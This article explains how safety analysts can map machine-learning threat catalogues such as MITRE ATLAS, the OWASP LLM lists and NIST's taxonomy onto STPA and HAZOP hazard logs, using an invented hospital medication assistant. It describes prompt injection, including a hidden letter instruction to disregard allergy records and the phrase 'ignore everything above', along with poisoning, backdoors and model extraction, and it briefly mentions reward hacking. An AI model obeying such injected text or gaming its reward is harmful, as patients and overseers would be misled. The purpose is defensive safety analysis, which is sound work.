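# Using catalogues of attacks on machine learning to identify system hazards

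## Hazards, threats and the main catalogues

A threat catalogue is a published, structured list of attacks, weaknesses or security risks. Several cover machine learning, and the best known are ATLAS, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE; the "Top 10" lists from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation; and a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These catalogues are mainly for people who build and defend AI systems. Safety analysts, who try to work out how a system could hurt people before it does, increasingly read them too, for ideas about what could go wrong.

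A threat catalogue lists what attackers do, whereas a hazard analyst looks for system states that lead to harm. Attacks are only one possible cause of these states, which can also result from sensor faults, stale data and tired operators. Analysts who use a catalogue therefore need to know how far a list of attacks can help them identify hazardous states, what it will miss, and when it will lead them to record the same hazard twice.

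### Losses, hazards and causal scenarios

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses "loss" for what various industries call an accident, mishap or adverse event. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders will not accept, such as death, injury, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in some worst-case conditions. In one of the handbook's examples, a nuclear power plant, the hazard is a release of radioactive material, because the plant's engineers can control the release. Whether it kills anyone depends partly on how close the nearest town is and on the wind, which the engineers cannot change.

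Leveson and Thomas warn against mistaking causes, such as "brake failure" or "operator is distracted", for hazards. A hazard statement names the whole system and a condition to prevent, as in "aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight". The wording stays the same whatever caused the condition, and on this view an attack is one more kind of cause.

A causal scenario is a chain of events and conditions that leads to a hazard, whether or not an attacker is involved. The hazard log is a team's record of each hazard, its causes, the measures against them and their current status.

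Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, use the example of a chatbot that recommends walking trails. One hazard they list is that the system recommends trails during hazardous conditions. The loss might be a walker's broken leg. Several causal scenarios could lead to this hazard. The trail database may lack last night's flood closure. The language model may receive the closure notice and garble it. Or someone may post a trail review with hidden text that instructs the model to ignore closures. Only this last scenario involves an attacker. The hazard log would hold one record for the hazard, with the three scenarios beneath it, a measure such as a check against the park authority's closure list, and a note on whether anyone has built the check.

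Hazards are hard to keep apart from causes. With help from a language model, Hong and colleagues generated 1,159 hazards from 145 losses and then merged the hazards into 50. One of the 50 is that the system lacks a central dashboard for monitoring, which looks more like a missing safeguard than a dangerous state. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to start grouping hazards once a list has more than about seven to ten.

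### HAZOP and STPA

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, specialists from several disciplines go through a design in a series of meetings, one point at a time. *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies*, a guide for process plants, calls such a point a study node. The team first states the design intention at the node, such as a certain flow through a pipe. It then combines guidewords with the quantities that matter there. The basic guidewords are no, less, more, part of, as well as, reverse and other than. For example, "reverse" applied to flow gives the deviation "liquid runs backwards". The team looks for a credible cause of each deviation, works out the consequences of the deviations that have one, and drops the trivial ones. It records obvious remedies, but the purpose of the meetings is to find problems. The final report lists deviations, consequences, actions and the people responsible,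 along with the cases in which the team chose to do nothing. Much of a hazard log can start from that report. The international standard for the method, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), also has guidewords for clock time and sequence, and its worked examples include a train protection system and an emergency plan.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how a system is controlled, in four steps. First, analysts name the losses and hazards and turn each hazard into a constraint, such as that aircraft must keep their minimum separation. Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram of the human and automated controllers, the commands they send and the feedback they receive. Third, they identify when each control action would lead to a hazard. Thomas (2020) sorts these unsafe control actions into types: the controller omits the action, takes it when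 it should not, takes it too early, too late or out of order, or continues it for the wrong length of time. Fourth, the analysts work out why a controller might act unsafely and why a sound command might fail to take effect.

The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe, illustrates the chain that the fourth step is meant to expose. Its descent engines had to stop at touchdown. Sensors on the legs gave false signals as the legs unfolded, so the software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024) identifies the unsafe control action as a command to disable the thrusters while the craft is in the air. That command resulted from a wrong value in the computer's internal model of the craft, which in turn resulted from misleading feedback. Leveson and Thomas use the case to show that a system can destroy itself even when every component works as specified. Although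 no attacker was involved, a catalogue entry on forged sensor readings might have led an engineer to ask the right question, which is roughly what people hope for when they use threat catalogues for safety.

Leveson and Thomas also report that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the scenarios that HAZOP and other older methods found, and more. However, Leveson devised STPA, and the handbook supports this claim only by pointing to workshop presentations. They also say that the second and third steps stay the same whether the analyst cares about safety, security or privacy, which needs less support. STPA can include attacks, but it doesn't provide a ready-made list of them.

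### Four common attacks

In evasion, an attacker alters an input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong answer, often in a way that a person would not notice. OWASP's *Threats through use* gives the example of an e-mail whose author picks words that will not trigger a spam filter. In poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, by tampering with the training data or the model's parameters. In model extraction, the attacker learns about a model's workings or builds a copy of it, usually by sending it many queries.

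Prompt injection is input that makes a language model follow instructions its developer did not intend. The attacker may type the instructions directly or plant them in a web page or document that the model will read later. Security researchers call the second method indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection and evasion both manipulate a model through its input, but OWASP notes that people reserve the word "evasion" for other cases, so two catalogues can use different names for closely related attacks.

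### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE (2023) modelled it on ATT&CK, its older knowledge base of conventional cyberattacks, and draws its content from real attacks and from demonstrations by red teams, specialists who attack a system to test it. The top level consists of tactics, the goals an attacker has at different stages, such as Reconnaissance, Initial Access, Exfiltration or Impact. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the website, lists sixteen tactics, and all except AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging refer to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The next level consists of techniques, the methods attackers use to pursue these goals. MITRE also includes mitigations, which are measures against the techniques, and case studies of attacks. In one, attackers fooled a facial recognition system at a foreign tax authority and caused losses of more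 than $77 million.

Each technique has a short entry that gives an identifier, a name, a description, the kinds of system concerned (predictive, generative or agentic AI, or the enterprise around them) and a maturity grade. The lowest grade, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), is "Feasible", for a technique that has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" and "Realized" mark stronger evidence. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets users separate emerging from mature threats by this grade, as well as a move to monthly releases and wider coverage of AI agents. The grade rates only the evidence that a technique works, so a safety analyst should not use it to judge how much harm would follow.

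MITRE's technique AML.T0015, *Evade AI Model*, is a typical entry. It describes adversaries who craft data or generate deepfakes so that a model misidentifies its input. Its examples are evading malware detection and getting through a biometric login. It does not mention cars or hospitals, so an engineer who works on pedestrian detection has to add the details of the vehicle, the road and the pedestrian.

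Some entries are further removed from any hazard. The first technique in the file, Search Open Technical Databases, is a search of the target's published research, which changes nothing in the target's system. Other entries omit the hazard. MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity* describes how degraded performance and lost confidence lead an organisation to waste time and money, which is a loss, but it does not specify what dangerous state, if any, the system passed through first.

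### The OWASP lists

OWASP publishes a ranked list of risks for applications built on large language models. Each entry is a category of risk, with an explanation, attack scenarios and mitigations. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August. Hundreds of specialists contributed to it, and its entries refer to ATLAS and NIST. A separate OWASP list covers AI agents.

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and poisoning of data or models. The other five are unbounded consumption of computing resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in embeddings (the numerical form in which such systems store text for retrieval), and poor handling of the model's output. The list combines different kinds of item. Prompt injection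 is an act by an attacker. Disclosure of sensitive information is an outcome and, for many stakeholders, a loss. Excessive agency, which means that a system has more freedom to act than its task requires, is a design weakness. Misinformation can occur without an attacker, since a language model can give a confident wrong answer to an honest question. The LLM list thus covers more of what a hazard analyst looks for than ATLAS does, but it mixes causes with consequences.

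An analyst who copied OWASP's ranking into a hazard log as an estimate of likelihood would be misusing it. Prompt injection came first for the third time running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports relatively few recorded incidents of it. OWASP drew on thousands of incidents for the edition, but practitioners' concern evidently also strongly influenced the order.

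The OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10 is a different, older list that covers machine learning models in general. The first entry in OWASP (2023) is ML01:2023, Input Manipulation Attack, which is roughly what other catalogues call evasion. On the project's page, OWASP promises to cover some non-adversarial matters as well, such as poor security hygiene in engineering workflows. OWASP also describes the list there as a draft that changes frequently, but the entries still have 2023 numbers, and the project wiki, where OWASP (2023) also called the list a draft, was last edited in August 2023. The project looks dormant, and analysts who cite the list should treat it as a draft from 2023.

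### NIST AI 100-2

The NIST document, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), includes a glossary and classifies attacks along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of its lifecycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge of the system. Each entry is a class of attack with a name, an identifier and a place in this scheme. For example, evasion (NISTAML.022) is an attack on a predictive system after deployment. The attacker aims to violate the system's integrity, which means making its outputs serve the attacker's purpose, and must be able to alter its inputs. The attacker's knowledge can range from everything about the model ("white-box") to almost nothing ("black-box").

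Attackers' goals are availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise and, for generative systems, misuse. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under all four. Each goal violates a security property, but violating the same property can have very different consequences in different systems. For example, a wrong label that is only a nuisance in a photo album could be fatal in a car. They acknowledge this dependence on context when they decline to recommend how much risk to tolerate.

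Vassilev and colleagues exclude two kinds of problem from their taxonomy. The first is conventional cyberattacks on the platform around a model, which they think belong in other taxonomies. For example, ATLAS covers the theft of a password to the model's server, but their taxonomy does not. The second, which matters more for safety, is failures that occur without an attack because of flaws in design or implementation, such as inaccuracy. The taxonomy therefore doesn't cover a pedestrian detector that misses people in heavy rain.

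### Attacks and accidents in one list

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to close that gap by tabulating adversarial and non-adversarial failures together. The group came from Microsoft and from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and Law School. The paper defines an intentional failure as one that an active adversary causes to distort a result, infer private training data or steal the algorithm. In an unintentional failure, the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

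"Failure Modes in Machine Learning" lists eleven intentional failures, including perturbation (its word for evasion), poisoning, model stealing, and attacks through the supply chain and through ordinary software bugs. For each, it records whether the attack compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, and whether the attacker breaks any technical rule of access. In seven of the eleven, the attacker breaks no such rule and submits queries or data just as a legitimate user would. In its example of model stealing, researchers recovered a credit-risk model from the company BigML with 1,150 queries in ten minutes.

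The six unintentional failures are:

- reward hacking, in which a system trained by reward finds an unintended way to earn it
- side effects, in which such a system disrupts its surroundings on the way to its goal
- distributional shift, in which the system meets an environment unlike the one in which its developers tested it
- natural adversarial examples, inputs that defeat the model although nobody tampered with them
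- common corruption, such as fog, noise or a tilted image
- incomplete testing under realistic conditions

Siva Kumar and colleagues revised the list after trying it with teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners. They report that Microsoft changed its development process as a result, so that engineers who build machine learning systems now assess threats before deployment. This is evidence that the list was adopted, but they give no figures on whether the engineers found more problems than before.

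The list separates attacks from unintentional failures more sharply than its purpose suggests. Its column for what each failure compromises gives "safety of the system" for every unintentional failure but for no attack. Yet its example of poisoning concerns a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Malicious samples at a poisoning rate of 8% changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. A hazard analyst would treat that attack as a central safety concern.

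Stop signs appear in both halves of the list. The attacks include a sign classifier with a hidden backdoor, which reports a speed limit whenever a particular sticker is on the stop sign. The accidents include a stop sign that the wind has knocked down, which researchers cited in the list consider more realistic than tampering. A security engineer has good reason to separate the two, since a defence against one does not protect against the other. A hazard analyst would treat them as two causal scenarios behind the same hazard, a vehicle that enters a junction without stopping, but the list has no row for that hazard.

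## How a catalogue entry is traced to a system hazard

The analyst has to supply the hazard, such as a vehicle entering a junction without stopping, because the entries in threat catalogues describe attacks. Leveson and Thomas require a hazard statement to name a system and an unsafe condition, and "prompt injection" names neither. Designers also can't fully control prompt injection. A hospital can't stop strangers from hiding instructions in a referral letter, but it can influence whether a resulting wrong prescription goes uncorrected long enough for a nurse to act on it.

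Leveson and Thomas warn that including a detailed cause in a hazard statement restricts the analysis, so that analysts overlook less obvious causes. A team that logs "prompt injection alters a drug order" as a hazard will look for defences against prompt injection and may never ask what else could make the order wrong.

### Sorting entries into the hazard log

A catalogue entry may name an attacker's action, a weakness, a consequence or a missing control, and each belongs in a different field of the log. Neither MITRE nor OWASP labels its entries this way, so the sorting below uses STPA's definitions.

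An attacker's action, such as the repeated queries in MITRE's *Extract AI Model*, is an event in a causal scenario. ATLAS techniques are by definition attackers' actions.

A weakness, such as OWASP's "excessive agency", also belongs in the causal scenario, but as a standing condition. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security tests of AI agents, gives the example of a mail extension that needs only to read messages but can also send them. The extra ability causes no damage until the model misuses it, and the damage is then the same whether an attacker or an ordinary error caused the misuse. The analyst can record the condition once and refer to it in several scenarios.

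When an entry names a consequence, the analyst has to decide how far along the causal chain it lies. The analyst records disclosure of sensitive information as a loss, and still has to write the hazard that leads to it. Misinformation comes much earlier in the chain. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP defines it as wrong or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a person, an automated workflow or an agent. Someone or something still has to act on that output, so the entry describes a deviation within a causal scenario.

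A missing control goes in the field for measures with the status "absent". For example, OWASP's entry on improper output handling mostly describes the lack of a check on the model's output before another component receives it.

Some entries need to be split. Infosecurity Magazine describes unbounded consumption as starting from a lack of limits on how much computing an application may use, which attackers can exploit to disrupt the service, run up costs or clone the model. The lack of limits is a missing control, the disruption is a deviation, the cost is a loss and the cloning is an attacker's action. Other entries belong within another risk's scenario. Hidden context exposure occurs when outsiders learn the instructions and other background material that an application gives its model. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP treats it as an amplifier of other risks,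 for instance because it can help an attacker to aim a prompt injection. In a hazard log, it is best recorded as a condition in the scenario for that injection.

### A hospital assistant

In an invented example, a hospital uses an assistant built on a large language model. The assistant reads a patient's notes, which include letters from outside the hospital. It retrieves passages from the hospital's library of treatment guidelines and drafts medication orders. A doctor approves, changes or rejects each draft, and a nurse gives the drug after approval. The vendor did not train the model on patients' notes, and doctors can still write orders without the assistant.

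The hospital's main concerns are two losses: a patient dies or suffers injury, or outsiders obtain confidential patient data. Three hazards could lead to them:

- H-1: An approved order specifies a drug or dose that is unsafe for the patient.
- H-2: A patient who urgently needs a drug has no approved order for it.
- H-3: People without authorisation can read patient data.

H-1 does not always lead to harm, because a pharmacist or nurse may notice the error, but in the worst case nobody does. In STPA, the assistant and the doctor are both controllers. The assistant determines what goes into a draft, and the doctor decides whether the draft becomes an order, based partly on the draft's information about the patient.

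None of the three hazards mentions the model. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) supports defining hazards at the system level. It applies STPA to events and interactions in the system around a model, and treats the processes inside the model as a separate research field.

### From entry to hazard

In forward tracing, the analyst starts with a catalogue entry and works out what the attack could do in a particular system. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes a method for the first part of this process. The analyst diagrams the data flows in an application that contains a language model, then uses ATLAS, the OWASP LLM list or STRIDE (a scheme with six categories of threat) to find the threats that apply. The analyst then describes each threat with the help of ATLAS and adds its suggested mitigations.

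The result lists threats and mitigations but no hazards or losses. The proposal is also at an early stage. Jedrzejewski and colleagues want a language model to do most of the work, but they had only tried ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo on the description of one simple application, and they give no figures on the quality of its answers.

A safety analyst has to carry the chain further:

1. Identify the component or data flow that the entry affects.
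2. State how the output of that component would deviate from what its designers intended.
3. Find the controller that receives the output and the control action that would become unsafe.
4. Match the unsafe control action to a hazard in the log, or add the hazard if it is missing.
5. If the chain breaks, record where and why.

The ThreMoLIA diagram is meant for the first step. Respan similarly advises naming the application feature that makes each OWASP category reachable. If there is no such feature, either the category is irrelevant or the team has drawn the scope too narrowly. The second step takes the idea of a deviation from HAZOP, whose guidewords can help with the wording. Steps three and four use STPA's concepts in reverse order. Neither ThreMoLIA nor the STPA handbook combines these steps into one procedure, and the fifth step comes from neither, so the procedure as a whole is an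 untested proposal.

Prompt injection affects the data flow that carries the notes to the model. For example, a letter in the notes might contain a hidden instruction for the assistant to treat all earlier allergy records as mistaken. The assistant could then draft an order for amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. That draft is the deviation, the doctor's approval of it is the unsafe control action, and the hazard is H-1.

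A legitimate user can also start this chain without malice. OWASP's definition, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, includes input from such users. A nurse might type "ignore everything above, wrong patient" to correct a single line, and the assistant might then disregard the whole record, including the allergy. The analyst should log this as a separate causal scenario because screening outside letters would not prevent it.

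### From loss to entry

In backward tracing, the analyst first works through STPA in its usual order, from losses and hazards to unsafe control actions and causal scenarios. For each event in a scenario, the analyst then asks whether someone could cause it deliberately, and searches the catalogue for attacks that would do so. This last step is an addition to STPA, although the CISAF procedure described below includes a similar one.

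Patients with arthritis, for example, take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. The hazard is again H-1, and the unsafe control action is that the doctor approves a daily order. The doctor might do so because the draft specifies "daily" and cites a guideline. A pharmacist may have typed the wrong word when updating the guideline, or the search may have returned a guideline for cancer, which has different dosing schedules. The model may also have garbled a correct passage, or someone may have deliberately altered the file.

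Only the last scenario requires the analyst to search the catalogue for an attack. Searching for the component (guideline library) and the deviation (altered content) leads to OWASP's entry on data and model poisoning. The other scenarios stay in the log without a catalogue entry.

An analyst tracing backward also considers why the doctor might approve a corrupted draft. The approval screen may cut off the end of a long line, where the frequency appears. The doctor may have approved thirty correct drafts that morning and stopped reading closely. Neither scenario involves an attack, but either would let one succeed, so a better screen would help regardless of what had corrupted the draft.

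### CISAF, a published backward procedure

*CISAF* (Liang, Mirkovic and Kocoloski, revised 2026) sets out a procedure for the shared computing facilities that universities use for research. The procedure works backward from what the facility is for, because many of these facilities have little money and few security staff. The paper demonstrates it on SPHERE, a testbed where researchers borrow virtual and physical machines for experiments.

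They list and rank five losses. A leak of experimental data comes first because nobody can undo it, and misuse of the machines, for example to mine cryptocurrency, comes last. Then they list hazards. In one of them, an attacker takes over the operations server, which could cause all five losses. For three of the hazards they draw attack graphs, which show each hop on the routes from a point the attacker already controls to the target.

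Liang and colleagues use ATT&CK only after they have the routes. They look for techniques that could achieve each hop and compare these with the facility's protections. On one route, a user breaks out of a virtual machine onto its host (Escape to Host) and then moves to the operations server using one of five other techniques. They judge that this attack is unlikely to succeed because of the protections but would have a very high impact, which gives a moderate risk. They record the result in a standard NIST table for risk assessments.

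Liang and colleagues define a hazard as a set of adversary actions that enables a loss. This definition doesn't suit safety work, because a failed disk that destroys a student's data would cause a loss without any hazard. STPA defines a hazard as a state of the system, whatever the cause. The CISAF hazards can often be reworded to fit the STPA definition. For example, "the attacker has access to long-term storage" can become "someone without authorisation has access to long-term storage", which also covers a mistake in the permission settings. Another CISAF hazard, a user who turns malicious, describes a person the designers can't control, so an STPA analyst would move it to the causal scenarios.

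The study also shows roughly how much work a catalogue search can take. Liang and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, judge whether SPHERE's protections covered each technique, and one of them then checked the answers. The three graphs required 448 judgements, or about 150 per hazard. The model marked 226 techniques as exposed, but the reviewer considered 124 of these protected. Of the 222 that the model marked as protected, the reviewer changed only 5. Some of the false alarms were based on network ports that did not exist. Others arose because the model treated an attacker with full control of a machine as able to use almost every technique on it. The search produced many more false alarms than oversights, although results from one model and one reviewer are weak evidence.

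Liang and colleagues show that a team can complete the backward procedure, but they did not compare CISAF with another method. SPHERE is also a conventional network, for which ATT&CK is the natural catalogue, so it is still unknown whether the procedure works as well with ATLAS on a system such as the hospital assistant.

### Five entries in the hospital

The table traces five entries through the hospital assistant. The chains are illustrative, and other chains from the same entries are possible.

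| Catalogue entry | What it names | Part affected | Deviation | Unsafe control action | End of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Attacker's action, or an innocent instruction | Patient's notes | Draft ignores a recorded allergy | Doctor approves amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy | H-1 |
| Data poisoning | Attacker's action | Guideline library | Draft cites an altered dosing schedule | Doctor approves daily methotrexate | H-1 |
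| Model extraction | Attacker's action | Interface for queries to the model | None in the hospital's drafts | None | No patient hazard; possible preparation for another attack |
| Misinformation | Deviation in the output | Language model | Draft misstates a correct guideline | Doctor approves daily methotrexate | H-1 |
| Unbounded consumption | Missing control, with several consequences | Server that runs the model | Draft arrives late or not at all | Doctor orders an urgent drug too late | H-2 |

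Whether the analyst includes the poisoning row depends on how broadly they read the catalogue entry. An analyst who took the title of OWASP's 2023 entry, Training Data Poisoning, literally would have checked the vendor's training data but not the hospital's guideline library. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* added embedding data, which can include the numerical form of a document library. Respan reports that the 2026 entry explicitly covers retrieval.

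Misinformation produces the same deviation as poisoning, but without an attacker. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* warns that unsupported claims can be especially harmful in healthcare. In one of its scenarios, which appears in the Japanese translation *LLM09:2025 誤情報 (Misinformation)*, a company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure that it is accurate enough. The chatbot gives poor information, patients are harmed, and the company is successfully sued. This could be used almost unchanged as a causal scenario in a hazard log, but it leaves out what the patients or their doctors did with the information.

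Unbounded consumption can lead to H-2 by slowing the drafts. An attacker might flood the assistant with requests that need heavy computation, or a faulty script might resubmit every patient's notes all night. Doctors can still write orders themselves, so the delay is dangerous only if they wait for the draft or have lost the habit of working without it. The log should include that condition, because if doctors regularly practised writing orders without the draft, a slow server would not lead to H-2.

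Model extraction does not lead directly to a system hazard. According to MITRE, its aims are to avoid paying for queries and to steal intellectual property. Both are losses for the vendor, but copying the model doesn't change the hospital's drafts. However, an attacker can later test thousands of hidden instructions on the copy, where the hospital can't see the attempts, and then put the most effective one in a letter. How well this works depends on how closely the copy resembles the original. MITRE describes access to a model as a way to gain information and develop attacks, and OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* warns that attackers who harvest a model's weights could go on to exploit it further. The analyst should therefore record extraction as an optional earlier event in the prompt injection scenario and link it to H-1 only through that scenario.

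An entry can lead to several hazards, and a hazard can be reached from several entries. Three of the five entries lead to H-1. Prompt injection can also lead to H-2, if the hidden text tells the assistant to leave out a drug, and to H-3, if the text makes it send notes to an outsider. Similarly, NCC Group's *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* describes how an attacker can use either poisoning or prompt injection to manipulate a model's responses to other users. Likewise, Escape to Host appears in the CISAF graphs for all three hazards, and all five routes to the operations server end with the same set of techniques.

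Leveson and Thomas already allow for this kind of relation between constraints, hazards and losses. In the hazard log, ATLAS identifiers therefore belong with the causal scenarios rather than in a single column beside each hazard, and a scenario may have several identifiers or none. Otherwise, three catalogue entries that lead to H-1 can easily be counted as three hazards.

### What each direction misses and costs

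Forward tracing misses hazards that need no attack, unless the catalogue includes them, as OWASP's does with misinformation. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that every AI in a system might operate exactly as trained and still lead to hazards. It also says the difference in speed between AI systems and the people who control them is likely to cause problems. The hospital assistant might draft orders faster than any doctor can read them, and none of the five entries would lead an analyst to that problem.

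*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a safety constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the deployed model. A routine upgrade to a more capable model could break that constraint without any attacker, and an analyst working from a list of attacks would have little reason to check for it.

The effort of forward tracing depends on the length of the catalogue and the number of components. The ten entries of the OWASP LLM list are manageable. Jedrzejewski and colleagues counted 58 techniques in ATLAS, only six of them specific to language models, and an analyst would have to consider each technique for every component it might affect. Much of that work ends with the analyst recording that a technique could not be traced to a hazard.

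Backward tracing misses attacks that the analysts can't imagine. A team that knows little about language models may attribute the amoxicillin draft to a missing allergy record and never suspect the letter. Preparatory attacks such as model extraction are also easy to miss, because no scenario about a patient begins with them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the manual steps in CISAF are prone to oversights.

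Tracing also takes a lot of work, even though language models can list hazards quickly. For the trail chatbot, Hong and colleagues generated all their hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars, but they explored safeguards for only three of the 50 merged hazards. To illustrate the search for unsafe control actions, they analysed a single control action, a change to the model by data scientists. Developers still had to judge which suggestions were relevant and important, and a hospital would need doctors and pharmacists for that work.

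The two directions miss different things, which is a reason to use both. Analysts can work backward first to identify hazards for the log, then work forward through the catalogue as a check. They attach each entry to an existing scenario, use it to add a new one, or note why it doesn't lead to a hazard. In the hospital, if the backward analysis had covered only the methotrexate order, this check would add the scenario of the hidden text in the letter, with model extraction as a possible first step towards it.

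## Turning catalogue entries into guidewords for HAZOP and STPA

One analyst can check a whole catalogue against a system, but a HAZOP team would need days of meetings. The hospital assistant has at least four flows: the notes and the guidelines that go to the model, the draft that goes to the doctor, and the approved order that goes to the nurse. If the team spent five minutes per flow on each of the 58 ATLAS techniques that Jedrzejewski and colleagues counted, it would need more than 19 hours. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) lists eleven standard guidewords, which would take the team less than four hours at the same pace.

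Even a short list of guidewords creates a lot of work. In Guiochet's example, a robotic walking frame helps patients stand up. This task has nine conditions, one of which is that the robot is in front of the patient, and six guidewords apply to each, which gives 54 possible deviations. Guiochet warns that using too many or too few guidewords makes the results of a HAZOP questionable. STPA has a similar problem. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), the number of items that analysts have to write down can grow exponentially.

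A team might still want to use some of the catalogue's knowledge in the meeting. In *Issues and Problems of Guide-word for Security and Safety on Risk Management*, Goromaru describes guidewords as hints that help people think of risks between components, which free brainstorming tends to miss, but considers the existing sets insufficient for systems with both safety and security problems. However, Guiochet knows of no systematic way to adapt guidewords to a new field, and no published set appears to come from ATLAS, the OWASP lists or the NIST taxonomy. The procedure below is therefore an untested proposal, and its examples are invented.

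### A derivation in five steps

1. Drop every entry that only prepares an attack.
2. Rewrite each remaining entry as a deviation of a data flow or control action, without mentioning an attacker.
3. Merge deviations that are the same.
4. Compare the result with the standard HAZOP guidewords and STPA's four types of unsafe control action.
5. Keep a word only if it leads the team to a question that the standard words would not.

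The analyst can immediately drop MITRE's "Search Open Technical Databases" and model extraction, because neither changes any flow in the hospital. The analyst should keep a list of dropped entries, since some may turn out to be early events in a causal scenario.

Rewriting an entry takes more care, because words such as "forged" and "tampered" imply an attacker. "The guideline gives a different schedule from the one the hospital approved" is better than "someone has altered the guideline", because it also covers a typing error. If an entry names a weakness, the analyst has to write down what the weakness makes possible. For example, excessive agency could become "the assistant sends an order that nobody requested". STPA already covers this as a control action that the controller takes when it should not.

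The guideword "other than", which means that something quite different from the intention happens, makes the comparison with the standard list difficult. Read literally, it covers nearly every attack, so few if any derived words would survive the comparison. In *Writing Effective Security Abuse Cases*, Srivatanakul, Clark and Polack (2004) illustrate it with an aircraft that lost its windscreen over Oxfordshire in 1990; 84 of the windscreen's 90 bolts were too thin. They acknowledge that "other than" can cover a huge number of possibilities and leave the analyst to limit them.

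The team doesn't need a new guideword for a deviation taken from the catalogue if a safeguard against the closest deviation covered by the standard guidewords would also deal with it.

### Six entries worked through

The table applies the procedure to five common catalogue entries and to the backdoor attack on the list by Siva Kumar and colleagues.

| Catalogue entry | Deviation without an attacker | Nearest standard guideword | Result |
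|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A guideline gives a different schedule from the approved one | Other than | No new word |
| Evasion | The assistant reads a dose in a scanned letter as a different dose | Other than | No new word |
| Unbounded consumption | The draft arrives too late or never | Late, no | No new word |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Patient data reaches someone besides the doctor | As well as | No new word |
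| Prompt injection | The assistant treats text in the notes as an instruction | As well as | New word: "as command" |
| Backdoor | Drafts are correct except when a particular feature is present | Part of | New word: "only when" |

Poisoning and evasion are treated as the same deviation, content that differs from what the designers intended. An attacker's faint marks or an accidental coffee stain on a scanned letter could make the assistant read 5 mg as 50 mg. Checking each draft against the approved doses and schedules would catch that error as well as one caused by a corrupted guideline, so the guideword "other than" is enough for both attacks.

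Disclosure fits the guideword "as well as" only if the team considers who receives a flow in addition to what it contains. Srivatanakul and colleagues use the guideword similarly, for a function that other users can reach as well as the intended user. The catalogue entry is therefore a reason to add "recipient" to the qualities the team examines, and the guidewords can stay the same.

Prompt injection also seems to fit "as well as", since it adds an instruction to the clinical facts in the notes. But a team that applies "as well as" to patient notes will probably think of extra facts, such as a letter about another patient. Checking the name on each letter would catch that error but would not stop the assistant from obeying an instruction in a letter about the right patient, so "as command" passes the practical test.

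In STPA, the same entry shows that the control diagram is incomplete. The diagram treats the notes as information, but the four types of unsafe control action apply only to commands. If text in the notes can direct the assistant, whoever wrote that text is in effect another controller. Once the analyst adds that controller to the diagram, the four types cover its commands. The guideword "as command" therefore serves mainly to prompt the analyst to look for arrows missing from the diagram.

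Whether "only when" should be a separate guideword is harder to decide. A team could read "part of" as "correct for only some patients", although in practice people tend to apply it to a single message with half missing. The difference matters when outputs are checked by sampling. A pharmacist who reviews every twentieth draft will soon find frequent errors, but might miss an error that affects only patients on dialysis. The cause of such an error could be a deliberate backdoor or a test set with no dialysis patients.

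The six entries yield two new guidewords, one of them debatable. A published list of attack-based guidewords also yields few new words. *Enhancement of Automotive Penetration Testing with Threat Analyses Results* (Dürrwang, Braun and colleagues, 2018) uses ten for cars, including delay, deletion, insertion and manipulation of a message, and the stopping or reset of a control unit. Delay corresponds to the HAZOP guideword "late", deletion to "no" and manipulation to "other than". Insertion produces a message that should not have been sent, which STPA already covers. Manipulation of firmware, also on the list, describes a cause rather than a deviation.

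Dürrwang and colleagues, however, use these words to find the causes of hazards that a safety team has already identified. The analyst fills in a template stating that a given hazard can result from, say, the delay of a particular message to a particular component through a particular entry point. It therefore does not matter that the words add nothing to the list of deviations.

### STPA-DFSec

STPA-Sec is a version of STPA for security, which looks for vulnerabilities instead of hazards but otherwise follows the same four steps. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020), in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, argue that it tends to overlook data outside the control loops, and confidentiality with it. Their extension, STPA-DFSec, replaces the control structure with a diagram of functions and the data that passes between them. It has three sets of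 guidewords:

- for vulnerabilities: confidentiality, integrity and availability
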